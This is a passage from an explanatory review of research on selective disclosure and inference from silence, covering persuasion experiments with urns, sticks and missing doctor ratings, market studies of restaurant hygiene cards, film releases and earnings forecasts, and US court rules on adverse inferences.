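Neither change was significant with human persuaders, but both were when a computer played the persuader and always followed the best strategy. Human persuaders followed that strategy only 84% of the time. At that rate, a project with a blue bin was worth about 12 points by Degan and colleagues' formula, so an evaluator who could keep 10 points instead was slightly better off taking the project. When the computer was the persuader, such a project was always worthless, but evaluators still took it 37% of the time.

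The groups were small, with 18 evaluators facing humans and 18 facing the computer. Everyone also played the blind version first, so practice may account for part of the change. Still, much as with the urns, evaluators discounted evidence that an informed persuader had chosen, but not enough.

Private information never hurt the persuaders, because evaluators were credulous, and it helped persuaders when evaluators could keep 40 or 70 points. In theory, it should have hurt persuaders when evaluators could keep 10 or 70, because a rational evaluator would become too suspicious. Private information also helped evaluators when they could keep 10 or 40, because an informed choice of bin reveals something about both bins. The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), also concludes that decision-makers don't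 allow enough for manipulation but may benefit from it.

*Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction* (Brown and Fragiadakis, 2019) also compared strategic with random selection. Fragiadakis (2026) still lists it as a working paper. Neither this study nor the Montreal one varied the size of the pool or the space available.

### What regulators could do about selection

Farina and colleagues point out that mandatory disclosure, the usual remedy for concealment, would achieve almost nothing in the urn game when the pool is large, because it would force senders to fill every space and they already do so.

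Mandatory disclosure could even do harm when the pool is small, because deception-averse senders with yellow urns sometimes hide a good ball, and making them show it would mislead receivers. To estimate the net effect, Farina and colleagues simulated the version with one space and one ball. The correlation between the urn's color and the guesses was 0.32 without the rule. The rule left it at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before, and raised it to 0.34 if their average guess after each ball became correct. The rule would help more if fewer senders were deception-averse.

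Banning selection directly is difficult because a regulator would have to audit how the sender chose the evidence or find a pattern across many disclosures. Farina and colleagues discuss three indirect approaches.

- A regulator or receiver can specify which evidence the sender must show. A recruiter might ask every candidate about the same parts of their work history, which in effect shrinks the pool. This can backfire, since with three spaces the best possible guesses were more accurate with ten balls than with three.
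- The sender can be required to show more, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one. In theory this always helps a receiver who can absorb the extra evidence. With a pool of ten, it helped these receivers a great deal. With a pool of fifty, their guesses were if anything less accurate with three balls than with one, although the difference was not significant.
- The sender can be required to summarize the whole pool, as nutrition labels and bond ratings do. This suits receivers with little time or attention, but a summary loses detail, and someone has to check that it is accurate.

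## Experiments that tell people about the selection

Regulators could also warn receivers instead of regulating senders. A few experiments compare receivers who got a warning with receivers who didn't, which the games with secret numbers and urns did not do. In other experiments, everyone got the same warning, so the results show how much error remained but not how much the warning removed.

### Telling people that they have heard one side

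People given the mildest warning learn only that some evidence is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave this warning to students who read about six legal disputes. In one dispute, a union representative insisted on talking to drugstore employees on the shop floor, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest. Some students acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting. The others read either one side's arguments or just the background. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

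The researchers tried to make it easy for students to allow for the arguments they had not read. They told students repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, and a reader could easily guess what the other side would say. Ideally, students would have made about the same prediction whichever side they read, but they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. Jurors predicted 11.3.

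The gap was wider when 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video. The students predicted an average of 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's speech and 7.7 after the defendant's. Across the six written cases, the bias was largest when the jurors were almost evenly split and small when they were nearly unanimous.

Students who had read one side were also slightly more confident. The researchers asked for a range that was 90% likely to contain the true number of votes, and the average range was 10.4 votes wide after one side's arguments and 11.1 after both. Their narrower ranges weren't justified, because they were no more accurate than jurors. Yet when Brenner and colleagues asked other students whether hearing both sides would make them more confident, 60% said it would and 25% said the opposite. Most people seem to know that one-sided evidence calls for caution, but they don't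 become more cautious when they read it.

The experiments show that the warning was not enough, but not whether it helped, because every student knew that the evidence was one-sided. The silence was also not suspicious, because the researchers had assigned the arguments at random. Students had to work out what the other side would say, but not why anyone would hide it.

### Telling people what the sender wants

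Barnett and colleagues tested their model of persuasive speakers with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but the judge can't. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The 723 participants played the judge, and they all knew what each contestant wanted.

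Suppose all lengths are equally likely, and the contestant who wants a verdict of "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, there is a 58% chance that the average of the five sticks is above 5 inches. If it is his longest stick, the other four are shorter than 6 inches, and the chance is 4%.

Before judging, participants looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show first. Two thirds expected the strongest stick and one third expected a weaker one. Barnett and colleagues then compared how the two groups reacted to a stick only one inch past the midpoint. On a scale where 50 is neutral, those who had expected the strongest stick put their belief in the contestant's side at 34.7, so his evidence had backfired. Those who had expected a weaker one put it at 50.1.

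Everyone knew the motives, so this experiment doesn't test a warning about them. But it does show that a receiver can know what a sender wants without concluding that he will show his strongest evidence. Some participants may have thought a contestant would avoid showing his longest stick in order to look neutral. Even those who expected the strongest evidence ended up far above 4%, although they may have thought that contestants usually, but not always, show their best stick, and few people use a slider to give an exact probability.

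Barnett and colleagues measured expectations instead of assigning them, so the link between expectations and backfiring could have another cause. Inattentive participants, for example, might have chosen a weaker stick in the first part and stayed near 50 in the second. The researchers checked for inattention and read participants' explanations, many of which seemed thoughtful. They suggest that a stronger test would first train people on senders who tend to show strong or weak evidence.

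Weak evidence for a claim can lower people's belief in it even when nobody has selected the evidence. Brown University (2011) described earlier experiments by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes judged it less likely than people given none. The university's example of weak evidence is a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid car. One explanation is that people think about the weak cause they were given and forget the others. A drop in belief after a weak argument therefore does not by itself show that someone has allowed for a sender's motive, which is why the difference between Barnett and colleagues' two groups matters.

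### Telling people that the sender held something back

Consumers often aren't told why information is missing. In the experiments in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read varied the explanation people were given. Harvard Business Review's article on missing product information drew on some of these experiments. In the first, 493 online participants imagined looking for a doctor and saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings. Some read that the researchers had randomly removed the fifth, and others that the doctor "did not provide" it or "refused to provide" it. Ratings ranged from 0 to 100, and the city's averages were between 78 and 85.

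| Explanation for the gap | Average estimate of the missing rating | Opinion of the doctor's competence, credibility and integrity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed it at random | 77.0 | 5.10 |
| Doctor did not provide it | 75.9 | 5.11 |
| Doctor refused to provide it | 70.4 | 4.48 |

Participants reacted almost identically to a rating that the researchers had removed at random and one that the doctor had not provided. This clearly demonstrates neutral inference, because participants knew exactly what was missing and had read who was responsible. Saying that the doctor "refused" to provide the rating lowered the estimate by 5.5 points compared with saying that the doctor "did not provide" it. It also made answers more varied, which would happen if some participants reacted strongly and others not at all.

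The second experiment, with 1,104 participants, included gaps that people could overlook. All participants read that doctors receive ratings on five dimensions. For some, the doctor's profile left out the entire row for trustworthiness. Others saw the row with an empty box or one of the two explanations, along with the range of ratings in the region, 51 to 99. A comparison group saw an actual rating, which let Sah and Read calculate what disclosed rating would make the doctor as attractive to patients as each kind of silence did.

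| What the profile showed | Willingness to choose the doctor (0 to 100) | Equivalent disclosed rating |
|---|---|---|
| No row for trustworthiness | 68 | 87 |
| Row with an empty box | 66 | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 60 | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 49 | 64 |

Pointing out the gap with an empty box did not significantly change participants' willingness to choose the doctor, but the explicit statements did. Even so, a doctor who "refused" did better than one who disclosed a rating of 52, for whom participants put their willingness at only 35 out of 100. A doctor with a poor rating would therefore have gained by hiding it, whichever of the four formats was used.

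Readers could reasonably infer more from "refused to provide" than from "did not provide", because a doctor who refused must have known about the rating and decided not to show it, so forgetfulness is ruled out. Sah and Read treat the two wordings as theoretically equivalent, since the doctor withheld the rating either way. In a later experiment, 19% of participants gave an innocent explanation, such as forgetfulness or a technical problem, when the profile read "did not provide", but only 8% did when it read "declined to provide". Some of the extra skepticism after the stronger wording is therefore a sensible response to extra information.

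The strongest reaction came from 117 students who could compare four doctors. One of them, Doctor X, had a trustworthiness rating of 50 and a serious conflict of interest. When the profile showed both facts, students rated their willingness to choose Doctor X at 45 out of 100. When the profile marked them "declined to disclose", willingness was 48, which was not significantly different. Willingness was 67 when the boxes were empty and 70 when the rows were missing.

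According to Sah and Read, the students who read "declined" assumed the worst. This slightly overstates the result, because the lowest possible trustworthiness rating was 30, not 50, and each group had only about 30 students. The experiment also doesn't show what effect the comparison with other doctors had, since every student could make it. Comparison was clearly not enough by itself, because students who saw an empty box beside other doctors' ratings still treated Doctor X far better than students who knew the truth.

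### Telling people the selection rule

Mutual fund companies usually have several funds and can choose which to advertise. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and the 100th percentile. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated advertised returns as if the company hadn't chosen which funds to show, unless the advertisement made that selection clear.

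In another experiment, Koehler and Mercer gave people a simple cue about the sample space, the full set of results from which the advertised ones came. The cue corrected the neglect when the company was large and well known. People's skill at statistical reasoning also made a difference. Koehler and Mercer conclude that investors generally understand how selection works but don't think about the results left out of the advertisement. The cue is similar to telling a receiver how many balls the sender drew from an urn, although receivers who were told this still corrected too little.

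In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested people who knew the exact selection rule. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely, and participants had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. If they said above, the computer showed them the remaining numbers above 100 and hid the rest. If fewer than three of the remaining numbers were above 100, it added lower ones to make three. If they said below, it did the reverse. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

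If a participant sees 150, says "above", and then sees 110, 150 and 110, each of the two hidden numbers must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70.

- The correct estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.
- Someone who draws a neutral inference fills each gap with 100, the average before seeing anything, and gets 120.
- Someone who forgets the hidden numbers and averages the visible ones gets 130.

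In this task, the 74 participants who had to remember the hidden numbers gave an average estimate of 119. A comparison group of 38 saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number, so they had the same information without having to infer anything. Their average estimate was 110. Across all eight tasks, Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Participants who had to remember the hidden numbers averaged 0.49.

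Few people were making neutral inferences, even though the estimate of 119 looks like the result of one. Across three similar versions of the experiment, 60% of participants most often gave either the correct answer or the average of the visible numbers. Enke then ran a version in which the computer hid four of eight numbers at random. The correct method was to count each hidden number as 100, so anyone making a neutral inference would have been right. Neglect was about as common as before, which means that many participants were leaving out the hidden numbers rather than counting them as 100.

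### Reminding people of what they can't see

These participants already knew the selection rule, so Enke could test whether a reminder would get them to use it. He randomly assigned 72 people to a version with a hint, and another 75 did the same tasks without it. The instructions described each number as a randomly drawn ball, and the hint told people to "also pay attention to" the balls that the information source did not show them. It appeared at the end of the instructions and on the screen where people made their estimates.

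The hint reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Since the hint added no information about the rule, its effect suggests that many participants knew how to correct for the hidden numbers but hadn't thought of them. Almost 80% of the participants Enke asked could correctly state the expected average of numbers above or below 100. In an earlier set of his experiments, in which participants estimated the average of 15 numbers, a similar hint also significantly changed estimates.

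The hint didn't solve the problem for everyone, and Enke suggests that some participants also struggled with the logic of selection. The numbers were much simpler than most real evidence, and he shows that extra complexity increases neglect even when the missing items are no harder to work out. In one version, every number was either 70 or 130. In another, the low numbers were all 70 but the high ones varied between 104 and 150. In both versions, a participant who had said "above" knew that each hidden number was a 70. Average neglect was 0.13 with the simple numbers and 0.25 to 0.3 higher with the varied ones, apparently because people busy adding up the visible numbers were less likely to remember the hidden ones.

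This makes the hint's success hard to generalize. An investor reading a long prospectus has more to distract her than Enke's participants did, so she may need a reminder more. But a reminder can only prompt her to use what she knows, and she may not know what the missing pages would contain. Enke's participants also got their information from a computer that followed a fixed rule, so they didn't have to work out a motive and could be certain that the numbers they saw were real.

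In Enke's experiment, participants completed three earlier rounds of two tasks each and got feedback after each round. The feedback didn't reduce neglect, so the hint did more than this limited practice.

### Asking people to imagine the missing evidence

People who are reminded that something is missing may also need to think about what it is. Brenner and colleagues tested this in their last experiment, with 149 students. All read one side of each of two legal cases and knew that the jurors had read both sides. Half just predicted the jurors' votes. The other half first said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read.

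This question reduced the bias by more than half. Students who had read the plaintiff's arguments predicted 7.1 more votes for the plaintiff than students who had read the defendant's when neither group was asked the question, and 2.7 more when both were. On average, students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. They seem to have been biased because they hadn't thought about the other side's case before being asked, rather than because they thought it was weak.

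Sah and Read tried a similar approach in their experiment with four kinds of gap. Half the participants estimated the doctor's missing trustworthiness rating before saying how likely they were to choose the doctor, and half estimated it afterwards. Estimating it first did not significantly reduce their willingness to choose the doctor, and the estimates made first were almost two points higher than those made afterwards. Sah and Read contrast this with an experiment by Kardes and others (2006), in which consumers evaluated a product more moderately if they estimated the missing information first.

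Brenner and colleagues' question may have worked better because students could imagine a reply to the arguments they had read. A union representative's complaint makes the drugstore's reply fairly easy to guess. A missing rating offers no such clue, so participants could simply assume it was average. Kardes and colleagues argued that consumers who notice an omission can fill the gap with a guess without becoming more suspicious of it.

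In their next experiment, Sah and Read asked 709 participants why the rating was missing and what lowest rating, from one to five stars, the doctor would be likely to show. Half the participants answered these questions before evaluating the doctor.

| Wording on the profile | Estimate without questions first (stars) | Estimate after the questions (stars) | Willingness to choose without questions first | Willingness to choose after the questions |
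|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did not provide" | 2.73 | 2.57 | 42 | 36 |
| "Declined to provide" | 2.42 | 2.58 | 34 | 39 |

The questions made participants more skeptical of a doctor who "did not provide" the rating. They became about as skeptical as participants who weren't asked the questions were of a doctor who "declined" to provide it. The questions didn't make participants more skeptical when the doctor "declined". If anything, they made them more forgiving, though the increase from 34 to 39 was not quite significant. Perhaps thinking about reasons makes people consider explanations the wording doesn't suggest, such as hiding when it sounds innocent or an innocent reason when it sounds suspicious.

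When asked, 86% of participants gave at least one reason that involved a deliberate choice, and three quarters of those participants inferred something negative about the rating. Only one person concluded that the doctor probably had a single star. But participants thought, on average, that the doctor would show a rating of 3.2 stars or better. If doctors hide everything below about three stars and very few have just one, two and a half stars is a reasonable guess. Much of what Sah and Read call charity toward the doctor may therefore come from believing that doctors hide mediocre ratings as well as terrible ones.

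### Inference from silence or distrust of the source

A warning can lower belief because people distrust the evidence they see or because they infer something from what is missing. Suppose a buyer starts at 50% and a favorable review raises her estimate to 70%. If a warning returns her estimate to 50%, she may only have stopped trusting the review. If it lowers her estimate to 30%, she must also have inferred something from the fact that the seller didn't show a better one.

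Few of the experiments can tell these reactions apart.

| What receivers knew, read or did | Main result | Could distrust alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the motives and expected the strongest stick (Barnett and colleagues) | Belief fell to 34.7, below the neutral 50 | No |
| Read that the doctor "refused" (Sah and Read) | Lower estimate of the missing rating and lower opinion of the doctor | Possibly |
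| Read that a company had selected the returns it advertised (Koehler and Mercer) | No longer took the returns at face value | Yes |
| Read a hint about hidden numbers (Enke) | Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 | No, since the visible numbers were certain |
| Rated the other side's arguments (Brenner and colleagues) | Bias fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7 | Yes |

The distinction hardly matters for mutual fund advertisements, since a good return picked from many funds deserves little weight anyway, but it matters more for the missing rating. A patient may dislike a doctor for refusing a request and so judge the doctor more harshly in every respect, including when guessing the missing rating, without considering which ratings a doctor would want to hide. Sah and Read's participants thought less of the refusing doctor's competence, credibility and integrity. Their estimates fell most when the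 missing rating was for trustworthiness and did not differ reliably when it was for availability. This pattern fits the dislike explanation, but it also fits Sah and Read's own explanation that patients may disagree about whether high availability is good, since a popular doctor is hard to see.

Brenner and colleagues' result is ambiguous in a different way. Students who rated the other side made predictions closer to the middle. They may have imagined the missing arguments, or the rating question may only have made them less sure of what they had read. Either change would have improved their predictions in these cases. If the missing side had an overwhelming case, only imagining its arguments would bring their predictions near the right answer.

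These experiments suggest that simply telling people evidence is missing has the least effect, though a reminder can help people who already know the selection rule. Telling people that the sender refused to disclose evidence has more effect, as does asking a question that makes them consider the missing material, at least when they have some idea what it would contain. No experiment here compared all these warnings on the same task, so the ranking could change with the kind of evidence.

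### Signs of overcorrection

In the experiments where the correct answer was known, none of the warnings made people too skeptical on average. Enke's participants still put too little weight on the hidden numbers after the hint, and Brenner and colleagues' students still favored the side they had read.

Sah and Read's doctors were fictional, so there was no true rating to compare with patients' guesses. But Sah and Read also asked 310 people to play the doctor and decide what to put on a profile. They gave each a trustworthiness rating of 50, 70 or 80, on a scale where doctors' ratings ran from 30 to 90. Of those given a 50, 28% disclosed it, compared with 54% for a 70 and 88% for an 80. If the three ratings are equally common, the average rating is 67 for all doctors and 60 for silent ones. A patient who drew a neutral inference from silence, guessing 67, would be 7 points too high, while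 one who assumed a rating of 30 would be 30 points too low.

People playing doctors hid conflicts of interest in much the same way. They disclosed a strong conflict 20% of the time and a minor one 42% of the time, and those with no conflict said so only 62% of the time. If the three cases are equally common, fewer than half of the silent doctors have a strong conflict, and more than a fifth have none.

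The students who compared four profiles may therefore have been too harsh. They treated a doctor who "declined to disclose" about as badly as one known to have a rating of 50 and a strong conflict, although many doctors who hid these facts would have been better. Sah and Read present this response as the skepticism that game theory predicts, but it would be correct only if better doctors disclosed. They do acknowledge that patients who don't assume the worst may be right when doctors disclose little.

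Doctors might disclose more if they knew that their profiles would show "declined". The people playing doctors expected patients to see only a blank space, and only 9% took account of how patients would interpret it when explaining their decision about the trustworthiness rating. The figure was 7% among 56 physicians and other health care professionals who did the same task. Most showed good ratings and hid bad ones. Senders in the games with secret numbers predicted receivers' reactions well when experimenters asked. If real doctors don't think about patients' reactions until somebody asks, a warning to patients may only slowly change what doctors disclose, and meanwhile a patient who assumes the worst will reject some good doctors.

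## Silence in markets and in court

Sellers in real markets often leave information out. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and that most groceries carried no nutritional information until the law required it. Sellers may stay silent because buyers are credulous, since skeptical buyers would avoid silent sellers. But they may also do so because disclosure is costly or because they have no information to disclose.

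### Why low disclosure doesn't prove that buyers are credulous

Suppose quality is again uniform between 0 and 1. In each of the markets below, exactly a third of sellers are silent.

| Market | Buyers' average estimate after silence | True average quality of silent sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Every seller has free proof, and half the buyers are credulous | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Eight in nine sellers have free proof, and no buyer is credulous | 0.25 | 0.25 |
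| Every seller has proof but showing it costs 0.17, and no buyer is credulous | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A researcher who counts only silent sellers can't tell these markets apart. Buyers are wrong on average only in the market with credulous buyers. To detect their mistake, the researcher has to compare what buyers think of silent sellers with what those sellers are really like.

Jin and colleagues list further reasons from the theoretical literature why sellers may stay silent. Sellers may avoid measuring quality so that nobody can ask for the results. They may also hold back good news this year because disclosing it would make silence harder to explain next year.

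Some sellers may even stay silent because they are very good. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants agreed to post their grade online after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less than the worse ones, so a diner who assumed the worst about silence would have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants in the county. Bederson and colleagues think the better ones were countersignaling, or showing that they had no need to boast.

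### What happened when disclosure became compulsory

When a law forces sellers to disclose, researchers can see what the silent ones had not disclosed. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after US law made labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, which fits the unraveling argument. But the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content, and sales of the fattiest fell significantly once they had to carry labels.

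Unraveling had therefore stopped well short of the worst product. But the lost sales could have occurred even if shoppers had not been credulous. If the unlabeled dressings had 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly assumed an average of 14, they would still have bought less of the 18-gram dressing and more of the 10-gram one once they saw the labels. Credulous shoppers would have assumed too little fat on average, so the unlabeled dressings as a group should have lost sales once labeled.

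German house sales come closer to testing this. Frondel, Gerster and Vance (2020) found in *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure* that owners lowered their asking prices when they had to disclose a house's energy efficiency. The effect was especially strong among owners who would otherwise have stayed silent. If buyers had already inferred the right amount from silence, these owners should not have had to lower their prices on average. But asking prices show what owners expected buyers to think, and senders don't always consider this carefully, as the people playing doctors in Sah and Read's experiments show.

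In *Can Information Costs Confuse Consumer Choice?*, Kiesel and Villas-Boas (2009) removed the seller's choice of what to disclose. They put labels on the shelves under microwave popcorn in five supermarkets for four weeks and compared sales with those in 27 other stores. A shopper who saw "low fat" under some brands could have inferred that the others had more fat. Kiesel and Villas-Boas found no evidence that shoppers did this, except when the label also cited federal guidelines. Shoppers may have paid little attention to nutrition, since a "no trans fat" label raised sales even though the information was already on the package. Shoppers also could not have known that the researchers had labeled every brand that qualified, so it may have been reasonable to infer nothing from a missing label.

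### Restaurants with no card in the window

In late 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and the county responded with hygiene grade cards. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others left the choice to the owner, at least for some months. Jin and Leslie used this difference to compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They had the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California.

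| Change after the cards arrived | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score (out of 100) | +4.40 | +3.25 |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | −20% | −13% |

Inspectors seem to have rounded up scores just below 90, so the fall in hospital admissions is better evidence of improved hygiene than the scores are. Scores improved similarly under voluntary and compulsory disclosure, but restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule. Jin and Leslie therefore warn against treating the similarity as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

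Revenue gives further evidence of how customers interpreted a missing card. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or a C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. These estimates group restaurants by the grade they earned, whether or not they displayed it.

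Jin and Leslie suggest that customers misunderstood the rules. News reports had emphasized that display was compulsory, so people who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector hadn't come yet. This was a good guess at first, since on an average day in the first quarter of 1998, about 85% of restaurants had not yet received a card. By the fourth quarter, only 4% were still waiting, while 34% had a card and were free to hide it. If one in eight of those restaurants hid theirs, a restaurant showing no card was about as likely to be hiding one as to be waiting for one.

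If this explanation is right, customers may have reasoned well from an outdated belief about how many restaurants had cards. They would have needed a specific warning, such as "almost every restaurant now has a card, and some don't have to show it". But nobody asked customers what they believed, so it is also possible that they overlooked the missing cards.

### Films that critics couldn't review

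Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold one until opening day. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them, and critics' eventual ratings placed these films a little above the 20th percentile on average. A moviegoer should therefore have expected a withheld film to be poor, though not the worst of the year.

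Brown and colleagues compared the revenue of films withheld from critics with that of reviewed films, controlling for critics' and fans' ratings, budget, advertising, number of theaters, stars and genre. Withheld films earned 20% to 30% more than reviewed films of equal quality. The two groups should have earned about the same if moviegoers had inferred the right amount from missing reviews. In an earlier analysis of 1,303 films, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), the same researchers estimated the difference at 10% to 30%.

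Other patterns suggest that moviegoers expected too much. Fans rated withheld films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than reviewed films of similar quality, as disappointed people might. The extra revenue was smaller in Mexico, where films often opened after American reviews were available. Brown and colleagues also considered whether studios withheld bad films that had excellent trailers. Studios would probably have advertised such films heavily, but withheld films with unusually large advertising budgets earned less.

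The link may still not be causal, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Studios never withheld a film that critics liked, and they may have withheld the bad films most likely to do well without reviews. The extra revenue was small and statistically insignificant from 2000 to 2005, when studios withheld about 6% of films, but large from 2006 to 2009, when they withheld about 18%. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios gradually learned how little moviegoers inferred from missing reviews.

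Another reason for caution is that credulity may not explain the whole effect. In the regression for opening weekends, each extra percentile in critics' ratings is associated with about 0.5% more revenue. A completely credulous moviegoer would expect a withheld film to be average, which is almost 30 percentiles too high. That error should raise revenue by about 15%. The estimated premium for opening weekends is 23%, though its margin of error includes 15%.

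Brown and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy model to explain the results. In this model, people stop at different steps of the unraveling argument. Moviegoers who take no steps expect a withheld film to be at the 50th percentile of quality, and those who take one step expect it to be at the 25th. Those who take two steps think the audience is a mixture of these two groups and expect a percentile between 12.5 and 25. This model fitted the data better than one in which everyone concludes that a withheld film must be the worst, and the estimated depth of reasoning was close to estimates from laboratory experiments.

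Brown and colleagues also think that many moviegoers don't know whether critics have seen a film. Someone who never looks for reviews behaves like someone who notices that there are none but infers nothing from it, so box office figures can't distinguish the two. A warning on the poster that critics had not seen the film would help the first person more than the second.

### How often managers withhold forecasts

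Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated how often silent managers are hiding an earnings forecast. They fitted a version of Dye's model to the pattern of published annual forecasts.

The method uses how often managers stay silent to estimate how many have information and how many are hiding it. In the earlier example with uniform quality, a researcher who observes 71% silence can infer that half of senders have proof and that 29% of the silent ones are hiding something. Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, explains the same procedure for a normal distribution. Bertomeu and colleagues also let a manager's access to information persist from year to year, because firms that disclose in one year are more likely to do so in the next. Silence can then affect what investors think in later years.

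Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that managers are unable to disclose 35% of the time. When managers have information, they withhold it 17% of the time, or in about 11% of all cases. Managers are therefore silent in 46% of cases, and they are hiding something in 24% of those, so an investor who assumed that every silent manager was hiding bad news would be wrong about three times in four. Bertomeu and colleagues also estimate that withholding raises investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%. They find that managers' concern for the share price reduces withholding by a third, because investors become more skeptical after silence.

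These figures can't show whether investors are credulous, because the model assumes they price silence correctly. If some investors were credulous, managers would hide more forecasts, and the model would wrongly attribute some of the extra silence to managers who had nothing to disclose.

### When judges allow jurors to infer the worst

In court, a judge can tell jurors what they may infer from missing evidence. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers emails and other electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party loses the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can replace it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge may tell jurors to presume the information was unfavorable to that party only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of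 it.

The committee that drafted the current rule, in force since 2015, reasoned that people deliberately destroy evidence because it is bad for them, while carelessness can destroy good and bad evidence alike. On this reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 0 for deliberate destruction and 1 for accidental loss. Suppose 100 companies each have an email that matters to a lawsuit, and half of the emails are damaging. Accidents delete five damaging emails and five harmless ones, and companies deliberately delete nine more damaging ones. Of the 19 missing emails, 14 are damaging, or 74%. If a judge establishes that a missing email was deleted deliberately, the probability that it was damaging rises to 100%, and if it was deleted by accident, the probability falls to 50%.

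A juror who knew only that an email was missing should therefore draw a fairly strong adverse inference. The rule is more lenient, because a judge who can't establish intent may not instruct jurors to presume that the email was unfavorable to the party that lost it. The committee cared about accuracy, but it also thought that companies were spending too much on storing information because they feared severe penalties.

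When a party fails to hand over information it had to disclose, Rule 37(c) allows the judge to tell jurors about the failure. Jurors then have to decide for themselves what it implies, much like patients who read that a doctor "refused to provide" a rating.

### When judges forbid jurors to infer anything

American judges give jurors the opposite instruction when a defendant doesn't testify at a criminal trial. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the trial judge had told jurors they could count it against the defendant that he didn't explain facts within his knowledge. The Supreme Court ruled that neither judges nor prosecutors may invite jurors to treat such silence as evidence of guilt, because this penalizes people for using a constitutional right. The Court also noted that an innocent defendant may stay silent to keep jurors from learning about earlier convictions.

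In *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981), the Court went further and required judges to tell jurors, if the defendant asks, not to infer guilt from the defendant's silence. It accepted that no judge can stop jurors from speculating, but thought an instruction could keep speculation to a minimum.

The rule applies even if silence is informative. Guilty defendants may well stay silent more often than innocent ones, but jurors must decide as if they didn't. The Court has accepted adverse inferences from silence in civil proceedings, where the stakes are different, and English law has allowed them at criminal trials since 1994.

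Telling jurors to ignore a defendant's silence might also draw their attention to it. In *Lakeside v. Oregon* (1978), a defense lawyer objected to the instruction for this reason. The Supreme Court doubted that jurors would otherwise have overlooked the silence, and let judges give the instruction even if the defendant objects.

Jurors seem to hold silence against defendants. In *The Silence Penalty* (2018), law professor Jeffrey Bellin reviewed mock-juror experiments and ran another with 400 participants. He concluded that not testifying hurts a defendant about as much as revealing a criminal record. Some of this harm may arise because jurors don't hear the defendant deny the charge and tell his own story. To measure how much it helps to instruct jurors not to hold silence against a defendant, an experimenter would have to show them the same silent defendant with and without the instruction.

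If the penalty comes partly from an adverse inference, jurors differ from many of the consumers described above, who infer little from missing information. Silence is much harder to overlook at a trial, because jurors have just heard an accusation and are waiting for the defendant to answer it.

### When true evidence misleads a jury

Judges can also keep relevant evidence from jurors. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, they may exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury, or of certain other harms, substantially outweighs its value. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, asked how excluding evidence could improve verdicts when jurors are perfectly rational.

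In Bull and Watson's main example, a man is accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. He may have a surveillance video that shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the store in time, but such a video is more likely to exist if he is innocent. Bull and Watson call this the face-value signal. His decision to show the video may also give jurors a second signal, the litigant-type signal, if they believe guilty and innocent defendants make that decision differently.

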